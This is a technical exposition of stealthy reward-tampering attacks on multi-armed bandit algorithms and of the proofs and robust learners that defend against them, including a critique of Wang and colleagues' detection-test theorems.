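Wang and colleagues didn't simulate Thompson sampling. The two bounds don't cover it because it has no fixed bonus and no uniform draws. Their more general bound applies to learners that perform well whatever their random draws turn out to be. They show that UCB1 meets this condition but don't claim that Thompson sampling does.

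## Guarantees that hold for every internal draw: the classes ERR and EARR

The bounds for UCB1 and epsilon-greedy under the homogeneity test depend on the details of each rule. To cover other learners, Wang and colleagues replace the rule with a condition that the learner's regret must be low whenever its observed averages are accurate. The condition has two versions, and only the weaker one allows the learner to fail when its own random draws are unlucky. Their proof that the test limits undetected attacks works only for the stronger version.

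### The two definitions

To handle reward randomness, both definitions are limited to runs in which the observed averages stay close to the true means.

Take any number η between 0 and 1 and any environment, meaning one reward distribution for each of the N arms. A learner is effective under control of reward randomness (ERR) if, for every such choice, there are two functions:

- a regret bound g(t, η) that is sublinear, so that g(t, η)/t tends to 0 as t grows;
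- a radius l(n, η) that is at least β(n) for every n.

These functions must make the following statement true. Suppose that, for every arm i and every round t from N to T,

μ_i − l(N_i, η) < μ̂_i < μ_i + l(N_i, η),

where μ̂_i and N_i are the arm's observed average and number of plays at round t. Then, for all large enough T,

R_T ≤ g(T, η) with probability at least 1 − η.

A learner is effective under control of algorithm and reward randomness (EARR) if accurate averages lead to sublinear regret whatever the learner draws. For an ERR learner, this guarantee also requires draws that are not too unlucky.

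The requirement l(n, η) ≥ β(n) connects the definitions to the test. When the test raises no alarm, all the observed averages of an arm lie within β(N_i) of some common value, but they may differ from it by as much as β(N_i). A guarantee that required more accurate averages would not apply to averages that far off.

Wang and colleagues define R_T as an expected value, which is a single number and can't satisfy a bound "with probability at least 1 − η". For the definitions to work, R_T has to mean the regret of an individual run, Σ (μ_best − μ_{I_t}), which depends on the arms the learner played.

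### Why UCB1 is EARR

Proofs about bandit algorithms often begin by setting aside the few runs with inaccurate averages. Slivkins calls the remaining case the "clean event" and notes that the rest of the proof then needs no probability. This is true of UCB1 because the rewards fully determine its behaviour.

Wang and colleagues give the calculation as part of another proof. Here l(n, η) = β(n), and d_i is the gap between the best arm's true mean and arm i's.

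1. After round (π²N/(3δ))^(2/5), every arm's bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_i), is larger than its radius β(N_i). The best arm's average is at most one radius too low, so its total is above μ_best.
2. Once a worse arm i has had 36σ² log T / d_i² plays, its bonus is at most d_i/2. Its average is at most one radius too high, and the radius is smaller than the bonus. Its total is therefore below μ_i + d_i, which equals μ_best.
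3. UCB1 therefore prefers the best arm to arm i from then on. In total, it plays arm i at most max{36σ² log T / d_i², (π²N/(3δ))^(2/5)} + 1 times.

Multiplying each count by d_i and adding up the results gives a regret bound of order log T. For the three headlines, this bound is about 1,865 lost clicks in a million showings. That is almost the same as the survey's bound on UCB1's average regret, but this one holds in every run with accurate averages. It also holds if UCB1 breaks ties at random, because the proof does not depend on the tie-breaking rule.

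### Why epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are only ERR

Wang and colleagues state that UCB1, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are all ERR and that UCB1 is EARR. They call this "not hard to see" and don't prove it for the two randomised learners.

In epsilon-greedy, the number of uniform draws doesn't depend on the rewards and is rarely far from its average. With three arms and C = 3, for example, uniform draws select a given arm at most 38 times in the first 10,000 rounds with probability at least 95%. Uniform draws also keep adding plays to every arm, so all the radii eventually fall below half the smallest gap. From then on, if the averages are accurate, the learner chooses the best arm whenever it exploits, and only the uniform draws add to its regret.

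"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Suppose epsilon-greedy has settled on headline 2 and its estimate of that headline's 20% click rate is almost exact. The accuracy condition doesn't guarantee that headline 1's average is above 20% until headline 1 has been shown about 950 times. With C = 3, uniform draws alone would take more than 10¹³⁰ rounds to show it that often. In most runs, the averages are much closer to the true rates than the condition requires, and the learner recovers far sooner. The definition of ERR only covers large enough T, so it doesn't distinguish fast recovery from slow recovery.

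Epsilon-greedy is not EARR, because an unlucky sequence of draws can cause large regret even when every arm's average is accurate. Suppose there are two arms and arm 1 is better by Δ. The learner plays each arm once, and in every later round it happens to explore and draw arm 2. Arm 2's average approaches its true mean, while arm 1's average stays equal to its first reward, which can easily lie within β(1) of arm 1's true mean. The regret is (T − 1)Δ.

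With C = 3, the probability of such a run over just 100 rounds is less than one in 10¹¹¹. But EARR allows no exceptions, and the exploration probability never reaches zero, so such a run is possible for every T. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. Its normal draws have no upper limit, so the worse arm could have the highest draw in every round.

It takes more work to see why Thompson sampling is ERR. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, compare the chance of playing a worse arm i with the chance of playing the best arm. They choose a threshold y between the two true means. Let p be the probability, given everything that has happened so far, that the best arm's draw exceeds y. In rounds where arm i's average is reasonably accurate and its draw is no higher than y, they show that

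P(play arm i) ≤ ((1 − p)/p) · P(play the best arm).

This is because arm i can win such a round only if the best arm's draw is y or lower, which has probability 1 − p. If arm i beats the other worse arms but the best arm's draw is above y, the best arm wins. With p = 0.9, the learner therefore plays arm i in this way at most once for every nine plays of the best arm, on average.

As the best arm collects plays, its draws concentrate around an accurate average, and p approaches 1 fast enough that the ratios (1 − p)/p have a finite sum over all plays of that arm. The remaining plays of arm i, mostly in rounds where its draw is above y, add a term of order log T, so expected regret is logarithmic. By Markov's inequality, the regret of a single run exceeds 1/η times the expected regret with probability at most η, which is the form ERR requires. Agrawal and Goyal use Beta draws and rewards of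 0 or 1, but their comparison of the two probabilities requires only that draws for different arms be independent, so it also holds for the Gaussian version.

A learner can randomise and still be EARR. For example, a variant of epsilon-greedy could divide the run into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and explore every arm exactly C times per block in randomly chosen rounds. Every arm then gets about C log₂ T exploratory plays whatever the random draws, though nobody can predict when they will happen. EARR excludes learners that can explore too much or too little because of unlucky draws, including epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling in their usual forms.

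### What the test guarantees for an EARR learner

Suppose an EARR learner runs the homogeneity test against a strong attacker. Let H be the amount by which the first-reward gap, r_1 − μ_K, exceeds 2β(1). Wang and colleagues prove that if H is positive and the test flags nothing, the learner plays the target at most

max{ g(T, η)/(νH), 16σ² log T / H², 2C(T)/H }

times, with probability at least 1 − η − T^(−8(1/2 − ν)²). Here ν is a number between 0 and 1/2 that the analyst can choose. With ν = 1/4, the last term of the failure probability is 1/√T, or 1% at 10,000 rounds.

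If the attack cost C(T) is o(T), all three terms are too, so such an attack cannot make the learner play the target most of the time without setting off the alarm. The proof treats the tampered rewards as genuine rewards from a different environment.

**Step 1: find an environment that fits the data.** If the test raises no alarm, the intervals of each arm i have at least one point μ′_i in common. Every observed average of arm i then lies within β(N_i) of μ′_i. The learner's data therefore satisfy the accuracy requirement of the EARR condition, but for an environment with means μ′_1, …, μ′_N instead of the real one.

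**Step 2: show that arm 1 beats the target in that environment.** The first interval of arm 1 starts at r_1 − β(1), so μ′_1 must be higher than that. For the target, suppose that it has M plays, where M is the larger of 16σ² log T / H² and 2C(T)/H, with C(T) treated as a fixed limit on the attacker. If it never gets that many, the bound already holds. At its M-th play, three things could place μ′_K above the target's true mean:

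- Tampering can raise the observed average by at most C(T)/M, which is no more than H/2.
- Luck can raise the clean average by (1/2 − ν)H or more only with probability at most T^(−8(1/2 − ν)²), by the usual bound on averages.
- The common point μ′_K can be higher than the observed average by up to the target's radius, which is at most β(1).

Adding these up gives μ′_K < μ_K + β(1) + (1 − ν)H. The lower limit for μ′_1 is r_1 − β(1), which equals μ_K + β(1) + H. Arm 1 is therefore better than the target by more than νH in the environment that fits the data.

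**Step 3** applies the learner's guarantee. An EARR learner with accurate averages has regret of at most g(T, η). This guarantee also holds on the tampered data, because the definition of EARR requires only that the averages be accurate. In the fitted environment, each play of the target adds more than νH to the regret, so the learner can play the target at most g(T, η)/(νH) times. If another arm is better than arm 1 in that environment, each play of the target adds even more regret, so the bound still holds.

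In the earlier ten-arm setting, where β(1) is about 0.36, suppose the first reward is 1.08 above the target's true mean, so H is 0.36. With ν = 1/4, arm 1's fitted mean is more than 0.72 above μ_K and the target's is less than 0.63 above it, so the difference is at least 0.09. With the bound on UCB1's plays, the theorem limits the target to the larger of about 410 plays and 5.6 times C(T) in 10,000 rounds. For the same first reward, the bound designed for UCB1 gives about 14 plays or 4.2 times C(T). The general theorem is weaker because it uses only the learner's regret, not its rule.

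The published proof by Wang and colleagues uses the target's average at the end of the run, when the number of plays is random and may depend on the rewards. Slivkins warns that the standard bound on averages doesn't directly apply in that case. Looking at the M-th play instead, as above, avoids the problem.

The function g also poses a difficulty. It depends on the fitted environment, which changes from run to run, but the theorem requires a single g for each real environment. This is not a problem for UCB1, because the limit on an arm's plays depends only on how far that arm falls short of the best, and the target falls short by at least νH. A complete proof for all EARR learners would have to show that one sublinear g works for every environment that might fit the data.

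### The threshold of 2β(1)

For UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, the first-reward gap had to exceed only β(1). The general theorem raises this threshold to 2β(1) because it compares fitted means instead of observed averages. One β(1) allows for arm 1's fitted mean being lower than its first reward, as in the earlier bounds, and the other allows for the target's fitted mean being higher than its observed average.

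With the higher threshold, the chance that an untampered first reward is high enough in the ten-arm setting drops from over 99.9% to 50% when the true gap is 0.72, and from 50% to about 0.02% when the gap is 0.36.

Most of the second β(1) seems to come from a loose step in the proof, though. The target's fitted mean can exceed its average by at most β(N_K), which Wang and colleagues replace with β(1), the value after one play, even though the argument is about a target with many plays. In the ten-arm setting, the radius is 0.36 after one play and 0.06 after a hundred. If the proof kept β(N_K) and applied the argument only once it was small, any first-reward gap above β(1) would be enough. The bound would then need another term for the number of plays the target's radius takes to shrink, but this number doesn't grow with T.

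The proof of this theorem assumes that the attacker leaves first rewards unchanged, although the theorem doesn't state this assumption. Wang and colleagues' own undetected attack changes the first reward of every arm except the target and the first arm played. The three steps above don't need the assumption, because they use the rewards the learner observes, altered or not. But like the earlier bounds, they give no protection if the attacker lowers r_1 enough.

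### Why the proof fails for ERR learners

For an ERR learner, the first two steps still work. The problem is in step 3, because the learner has low regret only with probability 1 − η over its own draws, and that probability assumes the draws are independent of the rewards. A strong attacker sees which arm each draw selects before setting the reward, so it can make the reward depend on the draw.

A hypothetical learner draws a whole number from 1 to 20 and reveals it by the order in which it plays its arms. If the later digits of the next few rewards encode the same number, it plays badly for the rest of the run. Otherwise it plays well. For any rewards fixed before the run, the chance of a match is 5%, so the learner has low regret with probability 95%. But an attacker who sees the number before changing the rewards can produce a match every time. The changes may be tiny, so the averages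 remain accurate and the test detects nothing.

An ERR guarantee with η = 0.05 means that, for each sequence of rewards, at least 95% of the learner's possible draws lead to low regret. The bad 5% can differ between sequences, and every possible draw can be bad for some sequence. An attacker who sees the draws can therefore choose rewards for which those draws are bad. With EARR, no draws are bad as long as the averages are accurate, so the attacker gains nothing by seeing the draws.

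The definition of ERR doesn't say how the rewards may depend on the draws, but Wang and colleagues must mean rewards that are independent of them. If the guarantee also had to hold for rewards chosen after seeing the draws, step 3 would work for every ERR learner. That would contradict their construction of an ERR learner that an attacker can always steer undetected.

Slivkins makes this precise by giving each arm a tape of rewards, written before the run begins. The learner reads the next entry whenever it plays that arm. The accuracy condition can then refer to the whole tape, whereas in the original definition it refers only to averages the learner has observed. Those averages depend on the learner's internal draws, which determine how far it reads along each tape.

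With rewards on a tape, ERR covers only an opponent who fixes all the rewards in advance, which *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* calls an oblivious adversary. Even a weak attacker is more dangerous, because it could fit later rewards to earlier draws. In the example with 20 numbers, it would only have to wait until the learner had revealed its number. *Beyond Reward Suppression* notes that research on robust bandits typically assumes an opponent who can't see the learner's action before corrupting the reward, so those guarantees may not hold against the strong attacker either.

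### Protection without EARR

EARR is sufficient but not necessary for protection under the test. Epsilon-greedy isn't EARR, but a bound specific to it shows that it is protected with high probability when the first-reward gap exceeds β(1).

The reason is that an attacker can't influence epsilon-greedy's uniform draws. A sequence of draws is good if it selects every arm often enough for the radii to shrink in time, but not so often that exploration takes up a noticeable share of the run. Whether a sequence is good depends only on the draws, so even an attacker who sees them can't turn a good sequence into a bad one by changing the rewards. For every good sequence, accurate averages lead to sublinear regret.

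This suggests a condition between ERR and EARR, under which a single set of draws, with probability at least 1 − η, must give low regret for every sequence of rewards with accurate averages. The theorem's proof also works for a learner that meets this condition, because step 3 fails with probability at most η, however the attacker chooses the rewards. For an EARR learner, step 3 can't fail in this way, so the theorem's failure probability doesn't need the η.

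Epsilon-greedy meets this condition, but the same argument doesn't apply to Thompson sampling. Whether a given random draw makes Thompson sampling play a worse arm depends on the averages and play counts at the time, and the attacker can influence both.

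## A randomised learner that can always be steered, and what this means for Thompson sampling

The theorem covers EARR learners, which have low regret whatever they draw as long as their averages are accurate. It doesn't extend to ERR learners, which may fail on unlucky draws. Wang and colleagues construct a counterexample, an ERR learner that they say a strong attacker can steer to any arm undetected, whatever the true means are. Lemma 6 describes a learner that has logarithmic average regret and responds to a code hidden in its rewards, and Lemma 7 adjusts this learner to make it ERR.

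### A learner that responds to a code

The learner is UCB1 with an extra rule that takes priority. Rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are coded rounds, and the rule works as follows:

1. In round 1, the learner plays arm 1. Each arm has its own opening value, which is an exact number. If the reward equals the opening value of arm k, the learner starts a pattern that favours arm k. Otherwise it runs UCB1 from then on.
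2. While the pattern lasts, the learner accepts only one exact reward in each coded round. After a match, it flips a fair coin. Heads means that it plays arm k in the next round, and tails means that it plays arm k − 1 (or arm N if k is 1).
3. After every other round, the learner plays arm k, whatever reward it has just received.
4. The first mismatch in a coded round ends the pattern for good, and UCB1 takes over.

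The coin also determines which reward the learner will accept in the next coded round. If the acceptable rewards form a numbered list, the first three flips lead to these branches:

```
Flip in round 1
├─ heads: round 2 must pay value 1
│  ├─ heads: round 4 must pay value 1
│  │  ├─ heads: round 8 must pay value 1
│  │  └─ tails: round 8 must pay value 2
│  └─ tails: round 4 must pay value 2
│     ├─ heads: round 8 must pay value 3
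│     └─ tails: round 8 must pay value 4
└─ tails: round 2 must pay value 2
   ├─ heads: round 4 must pay value 3
   │  ├─ heads: round 8 must pay value 5
   │  └─ tails: round 8 must pay value 6
   └─ tails: round 4 must pay value 4
      ├─ heads: round 8 must pay value 7
      └─ tails: round 8 must pay value 8
```

Each flip doubles the number of branches, and no two branches have the same value in the same round. By round 1,024, there are 1,024 equally likely branches.

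### Why the pattern soon breaks without an attacker

If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the pattern never starts, because the chance of drawing any one exact number is zero. The learner is then UCB1 from round 2 onwards. The coin matters only when an arm can give some of the listed values with positive probability.

Suppose the favoured arm returns value 3 with probability 0.5, value 6 with probability 0.3, and something else otherwise. In round 8, each branch of the tree has probability 1/8, so the chance of a match is at most 0.5/8 + 0.3/8, or 10%. No distribution can raise this chance above 1/8, because the probabilities of the eight values add up to at most 1. In general, the pattern survives coded round t with probability at most 1/t, for t of 4 or more.

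The clean regret therefore stays logarithmic. Wang and colleagues show that a pattern breaks in round t with probability at most 4/t. If it does, it has wasted at most t rounds, so each coded round adds at most 4 wasted plays on average. The first million rounds include 20 coded rounds, so the pattern adds fewer than 80 plays of a worse arm to those UCB1 would make anyway. Wang and colleagues give a looser bound, six times UCB1's number of plays plus about 4 log₂ T, but their argument works without the factor of six.

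### What an attacker can do with it

An attacker who sees which arms the learner plays can work out every coin flip, and so knows which reward will continue the pattern. The attacker supplies that reward in each coded round, which keeps the pattern going until the end of the run. The learner then plays the target in every round except possibly round 1 and the rounds that follow a flip.

Over a million rounds, the attacker alters at most 20 rewards and the learner plays other arms at most 21 times. The size of each change depends on how far the coded values lie from the true means, but not on T. With probability at least 1 − η, the learner plays the target T − O(log T) times, at a cost of

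O( log T · √(log(1/η)) ).

The attacker doesn't need to see the arm before altering the reward. In round 2, a weak attacker can prepare one change for each of the two arms the coin might select. In later coded rounds, the learner is certain to play the favoured arm, and its earlier choices have already revealed the coin flips. The coin protects the learner only against an attacker who must fix all the rewards before the run begins.

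Wang and colleagues also claim that the homogeneity test is unlikely to detect the attack, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that the target's rewards are genuine, even though coded rounds 4, 8, 16 and so on all fall on the target. If the coded values are far from the target's true mean, the target's average can start near those values and then drift to the true mean as genuine rewards come in. The test is designed to flag this kind of change. A learner that reserved one arm for the coded rewards and favoured a different target arm would probably avoid the problem, because the attacker could then keep all of the first arm's observed rewards close together and leave the target's rewards unaltered.

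### What makes the learner ERR

When the pattern ends, the learner in Lemma 6 discards its data and starts UCB1 from scratch. ERR is a condition on the averages of all the data, which could be accurate even if the averages of the data collected after the restart were not. The learner in Lemma 7 therefore keeps its data.

Once the pattern has ended, and if the averages are accurate, the earlier calculation for UCB1 bounds the number of times worse arms are played. The only other source of regret is the pattern itself, which continues past round log T with probability less than 2/log T. (The published proof has 1/log T because it uses a smaller constant than the one in Lemma 6.) As T grows, this probability falls below any fixed η > 0, as ERR requires.

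The learner isn't EARR. If a worse arm always gives a reward of 1, the learner has started a pattern that favours this arm, and every flip comes up heads, then the pattern never breaks and regret is linear even though the averages are accurate. The chance of this is only about 1 in T, but that is enough to rule out EARR.

A deterministic learner could also have a trigger, such as a fixed list of distinct rewards. Independent draws from one arm produce m distinct values in a given order with probability at most m^(−m), which is one in ten billion for m = 10, so the trigger would hardly affect the learner's average regret. But the learner wouldn't be ERR, because it would always play badly on a reward sequence that contained the list. The coin avoids this problem because any sequence fixed in advance is bad for only a small share of the possible flips.

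So the coin lets a learner with the trigger pass a stricter test of good performance, but it doesn't create the vulnerability. Someone who ran the learner on ordinary data would almost certainly see it behave exactly like UCB1.

### What the construction proves

Setting aside the gap in its proof about detection, Lemma 7 shows that being ERR isn't enough to protect a learner from undetected steering. It doesn't show that every ERR learner is vulnerable. Epsilon-greedy, for example, is ERR but has its own guarantee under the test.

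The paper's introduction goes further, claiming that for general bandit algorithms, "especially when the algorithm itself is stochastic, stealthy attacks can almost always succeed". The evidence is two versions of one specially built learner, which in effect has a trigger, a secret sequence of rewards that makes it ignore the data. Neither epsilon-greedy nor Thompson sampling has such a trigger.

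### Thompson sampling has no theorem either way

Neither result applies to Thompson sampling. The general theorem doesn't protect it because it isn't EARR, and the attack in Lemma 7 doesn't work on it because it has no coded pattern.

Later research doesn't seem to have settled the question. Zeng and colleagues show that fake records can steer Thompson sampling, but they acknowledge that their model leaves out the risk of detection and learners that filter their data.

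*Beyond Reward Suppression* also attacks Thompson sampling with no detection test in place, but the homogeneity test would probably catch the attack when the target's mean is near the lowest reward. In the earlier example with two arms and a million rounds, the attacker adds about 50,000 top ratings for the target before the first round. These put the target's average close to 1, with a radius of only 0.016. Genuine ratings near 0 then pull the average down, and the intervals would stop overlapping after roughly 2,000 of them. A more careful attack might still escape the test.

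As Wang and colleagues note, Feng and colleagues proved in 2020 that ordinary Thompson sampling, UCB and epsilon-greedy are robust to an attacker who can't lower rewards. That result doesn't cover an attacker who lowers the rewards of non-target arms. In *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits*, Xu, Wang and Singh (2026) prove near-optimal regret against a strong attacker, but they replace the distributions from which the learner draws, so their result doesn't apply to ordinary Thompson sampling with a test.

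Some experimental evidence suggests that randomness helps, but it comes from a different problem. *Learning to Attack* (2026) tested attacks on five neural contextual bandits, which use a neural network to predict rewards from information about each situation. The attacker altered this information instead of the rewards. NeuralTS, the version based on Thompson sampling, consistently had lower regret under attack than the others, and the attack succeeded against it 66% of the time. *Learning to Attack* attributes this to the random choice of arms. However, the five learners differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of randomness.

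### A sketch for Thompson sampling under the test

The argument that protects UCB1 suggests what should happen to Thompson sampling, though the following is a sketch, not a proof. The sketch uses the Gaussian version, in which the draw for an arm with n plays has standard deviation 1/√n.

Suppose the first-reward gap exceeds β(1) by an amount D. As long as the test raises no alarm, arm 1's average after n plays stays above

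r_1 − β(1) − β(n) = μ_K + D − β(n).

The attacker can therefore push it at most β(n) − D below the target's true mean. If the learner has played the target many times, and the attacker hasn't raised its average noticeably, the target's draw is close to μ_K. Arm 1 then has the higher draw with probability at least about

1 − Φ( √n · (β(n) − D) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

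This probability depends on n but not on T. Without a test, the attacker can lower an arm's average more in a longer run, and Zuo's attack uses this to make further plays of the arm very unlikely. The test limits how far the average can fall. As n grows, √n · β(n) increases only like √(log n), while √n · D increases like √n, so the probability never falls below some fixed positive level.

In each round, the learner then has at least that chance of playing an arm other than the target. It draws afresh each time, so the attacker can't ensure that arm 1 keeps losing. Over a long run, the other arms get at least a fixed share of the plays, so an undetected attack can't reach T − o(T) plays of the target. The target's share should also fall over time, because each new play of arm 1 raises the lower bound on its average.

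If the first-reward gap is below β(1), the attacker can keep arm 1's average below the target's by a fixed distance d without setting off the alarm. After about 2 log T / d² plays, arm 1 has less than a 1/T chance per round of having the higher draw. Thompson sampling therefore seems to have the same threshold as UCB1 and epsilon-greedy.

### How long the protection could take

With σ = 1, N = 10 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 3.60. After one play, arm 1's average is its first reward, which is well above the target's mean. The learner should therefore soon play arm 1 again, and the attacker can then lower the new reward to bring the average down to its floor.

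If the first-reward gap is just above β(1), arm 1's average after two plays can be 2.81 below the target's mean. That is 3.97 standard deviations of the draw, so arm 1 beats the target in about 1 round in 28,000. One altered reward can therefore keep the learner away from arm 1 for tens of thousands of rounds.

A larger first-reward gap makes the wait much shorter. The table assumes that the attacker returns arm 1's average to its floor after every play and that no other arm competes with the target. The last column is the sum of the expected waits until the floor reaches the target's true mean.

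| First-reward gap minus β(1) | Lowest chance per round that arm 1 beats the target | Rounds until the floor reaches the target's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 190 | about 700 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,100 | about 25,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 23,000 | about 900,000 |

In the middle row, the learner plays arm 1 only about 130 times in those 25,000 rounds and plays the target in almost all the others. If the run ended there, the attacker would have controlled nearly all of it undetected, before the theoretical protection took effect.

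UCB1 does much better in the last row. If the attacker changes the rewards by a total of less than about 1,500, the earlier bound implies that UCB1 will almost certainly play the target no more than about 18,000 times in a million rounds. UCB1's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing until it plays that arm again, whereas Thompson sampling's chance of returning to the arm stays the same until it does.

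The wait also depends heavily on the noise level σ. The width of Thompson sampling's draws doesn't change with σ, but how far an attacker can lower an average undetected is proportional to σ. For a first-reward gap just above β(1), arm 1's chance of beating the target after two plays would be about 1 in 3 at σ = 0.1 and about 1 in 10¹⁵ at σ = 2. If the learner scaled its draws by σ, the chance would be 1 in 28,000 for any σ.

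Bad luck early on can have the same effect without an attacker. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) studies algorithms designed to minimise average regret, and finds that their regret is occasionally very large. The most likely cause is that the best arm gives low rewards in its first few plays, so the learner underestimates it and rarely tries it again. Under the homogeneity test, an attacker can produce these low early rewards deliberately, because the test allows the most tampering when an arm has had few plays.

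Simulations could test the sketch. Wang and colleagues' experiment with first-reward gaps 20% above and below β(1) would be a good starting point, but its noise level of σ = 0.1 would make Thompson sampling look unusually safe. At σ = 1, the larger gap would be 0.72 above the threshold, where the sketch predicts a wait of a few thousand rounds.

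## Randomness added on purpose as a defence

Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling randomise to explore, and any protection against tampering is a side effect. Several other learners were designed to withstand corrupted rewards, and most of these also use random draws. Here C is the attacker's total corruption, not epsilon-greedy's exploration constant.

### Exploration that never fades

Zuo proposes two "smoothed responses" to a strong attacker, who sees the chosen arm before altering its reward. Both assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, before and after the attack, and that C is o(T), though the learner doesn't need to know C.

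If a learner always plays the arm with the highest average, a tiny change in the averages can move all of its plays from one arm to another. Smoothing makes this response less abrupt. In the "smoothed myopic response", the learner plays each arm other than the current leader with probability ρ, and the leader with probability 1 − (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of arms. This is epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate of Nρ.

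A fixed rate makes regret linear, so Zuo uses another measure of success. Let REW be the sum of the true means of the arms played, and OPT the sum from playing the best arm throughout. The learner has a competitive ratio of 1 − κ if, with high probability,

REW ≥ (1 − κ) · OPT − o(T).

The result by He and colleagues mentioned earlier means that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against a strong attacker. Zuo deduces from this that for every learner there is a fixed κ > 0 and a sublinear attack that keeps the learner's ratio at or below 1 − κ.

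The smoothed learner can come as close to 1 as its designer likes because forced plays use up the attacker's budget. Suppose the best arm is better than the target by Δ. As with ordinary epsilon-greedy, each play of the best arm costs the attacker about Δ, and the learner plays it at least ρt times in t rounds on average. The budget therefore lasts about C/(ρΔ) rounds, which is o(T) if C is. After that, the learner loses reward only through its forced exploration, which costs at most (N − 1)ρ · OPT. Setting ρ = κ/N keeps this below κ · OPT. (Zuo's proof uses half that value, which leaves a margin for unlucky draws.)

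Zuo tested this with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and changed every 1 from the better arm to 0. More exploration helped the learner find the better arm sooner but reduced its reward later. The table shows expected values calculated for this set-up.

| ρ | Rounds until the better arm leads again | Reward without an attack | Reward under attack |
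|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 100,000 | 49,700 | 20,300 |
| 0.05 | 66,700 | 48,500 | 30,500 |
| 0.10 | 33,300 | 47,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.20 | 16,700 | 44,000 | 41,000 |

At ρ = 0.01, the ratio would eventually exceed 0.99, but the run ends before the attack does. Getting the ratio closer to 1 takes proportionally longer.

This protection also lowers the learner's reward when nobody is attacking. With ρ = 1/30, the news site with three headlines would lose about 10,000 clicks in a million showings, compared with at most about 1,870 for UCB1. As before, exploring on a fixed timetable would give the same protection against a strong attacker.

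Zuo's other method, the "quantal response", comes from a behavioural economics model of people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. The learner plays arm i with probability proportional to exp(λμ̂_i/μ̂_best), where μ̂_best is the highest average and a larger λ means less exploration. Zuo proves the same kind of guarantee for this method, although its exploration depends on the data. For two arms and κ = 0.1, the proof sets λ = 40. If the attacker changes the better arm's first reward to 0 and the target's average is positive, the learner returns to the better arm with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per round. One altered reward is therefore enough for the attack to succeed in any run of realistic length, although the theorem still holds in the limit. A λ of 6 would raise that probability to about 1 in 400, and the learner would lose at most 5% of the best possible reward if its averages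 were accurate.

### Sampling among parallel learners

Drawing arms at random can protect against a weak attacker, who must act before the arm is drawn, in a way that a fixed schedule can't. Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a deterministic algorithm that plays the arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. An attacker who corrupts the first O(log T) rounds can make the algorithm drop the best arm permanently.

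Their solution runs several copies of the algorithm, called layers, each with its own data. In each round, the learner picks one layer at random, and only that layer chooses an arm and learns from the reward. The learner picks some layers often, so they learn quickly, and others rarely, so they learn slowly but receive little of the corruption.

Suppose the learner picks layer 1 with probability 1/2, layer 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, and the attacker changes the rewards by 1 in each of 64 rounds, so C = 64. Layer 1 receives 32 corrupted rewards on average. Layer 6, which the learner picks with probability 1/64, receives

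64 × 1/64 = 1.

The attacker can choose the 64 rounds but can't know which of them will go to layer 6. That layer receives no corrupted reward in 36% of runs and more than four in only 0.3%. For any C, a layer picked with probability 1/C receives one unit of corruption on average. The layer can therefore widen its confidence intervals by a small allowance that doesn't depend on C. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023), which extends the method to continuous ranges of arms, shows that with high probability, layers that tolerate more than C receive at most O(ln(T/δ)) corruption.

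The learner doesn't need to know C, because a million rounds require only about 20 layers and one of them will be slow enough. When a slow layer drops an arm, all the faster layers must drop it too, which corrects their mistakes. But layer 6 needs 32,000 rounds to collect 500 rewards, and the faster layers may play a bad arm throughout that time. This delay is why C multiplies the usual regret in the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

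O( Σ [ (N · C · log(NT/δ) + log T) / d_i ] · log(NT/δ) ).

Here d_i is the gap between the best arm and arm i, and the sum leaves out the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that if a learner has logarithmic regret without corruption, its regret under corruption must grow at least linearly with C.

### Sampling arms in epochs

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace the layers with a single learner called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs that grow roughly fourfold in length:

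1. At the start of an epoch, the learner has an estimate of how far each arm falls short of the best one, based only on the previous epoch.
2. It sets a planned number of plays n_i for each arm, in proportion to one over the square of that estimate. The epoch lasts L = Σ n_i rounds, and in each round the learner draws arm i with probability n_i/L.
3. At the end, it computes new averages from this epoch's rewards alone.

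The learner never drops an arm, so an arm that looks bad because of tampering is still played in every epoch. The random draws also protect the averages of rarely played arms. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds, and the best arm looks bad and has only 100 planned plays. A weak attacker who subtracts 1 from its reward in 50 of those rounds affects an expected 0.5 plays, which lowers the arm's average by an expected 0.005. In general, total corruption of C within an epoch of L rounds moves any arm's average by about C/L, however rarely the learner plays that arm.

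An error of C/L can make a worse arm look good during the next epoch, which may be up to about 4N times as long. The resulting loss is of order NC, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the total regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

O( NC + Σ (log T / d_i) · log((N/δ) log T) ).

Corruption now adds to the usual regret instead of multiplying it. For ten arms with nine gaps of 0.1, the corruption term falls from about 900C in the earlier bound to 10C, ignoring constants and logarithms. An example in the same paper shows that BARBAR can lose on the order of NC.

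The best later result, from *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), removes the factor N by using BARBAT, a version of BARBAR whose changes include a different failure probability in each epoch. BARBAT's corruption term is of order C, which matches the linear growth that Lykouris and colleagues showed to be necessary. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) methods, a family of randomised learners that includes Exp3, also achieve optimal regret under corruption.

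If C grows more slowly than T, each of these bounds does too for fixed gaps, so a weak attacker can't get the target chosen in almost every round. Unlike mean-based learners such as UCB1, BARBAR discards false averages after one epoch. Its constants are large, though. With two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the first epoch takes about 18,000 rounds, during which the learner plays both arms equally often.

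### When the attacker sees the draw

Random draws don't protect the layers or BARBAR against a strong attacker, because that attacker sees which arm the learner has drawn.

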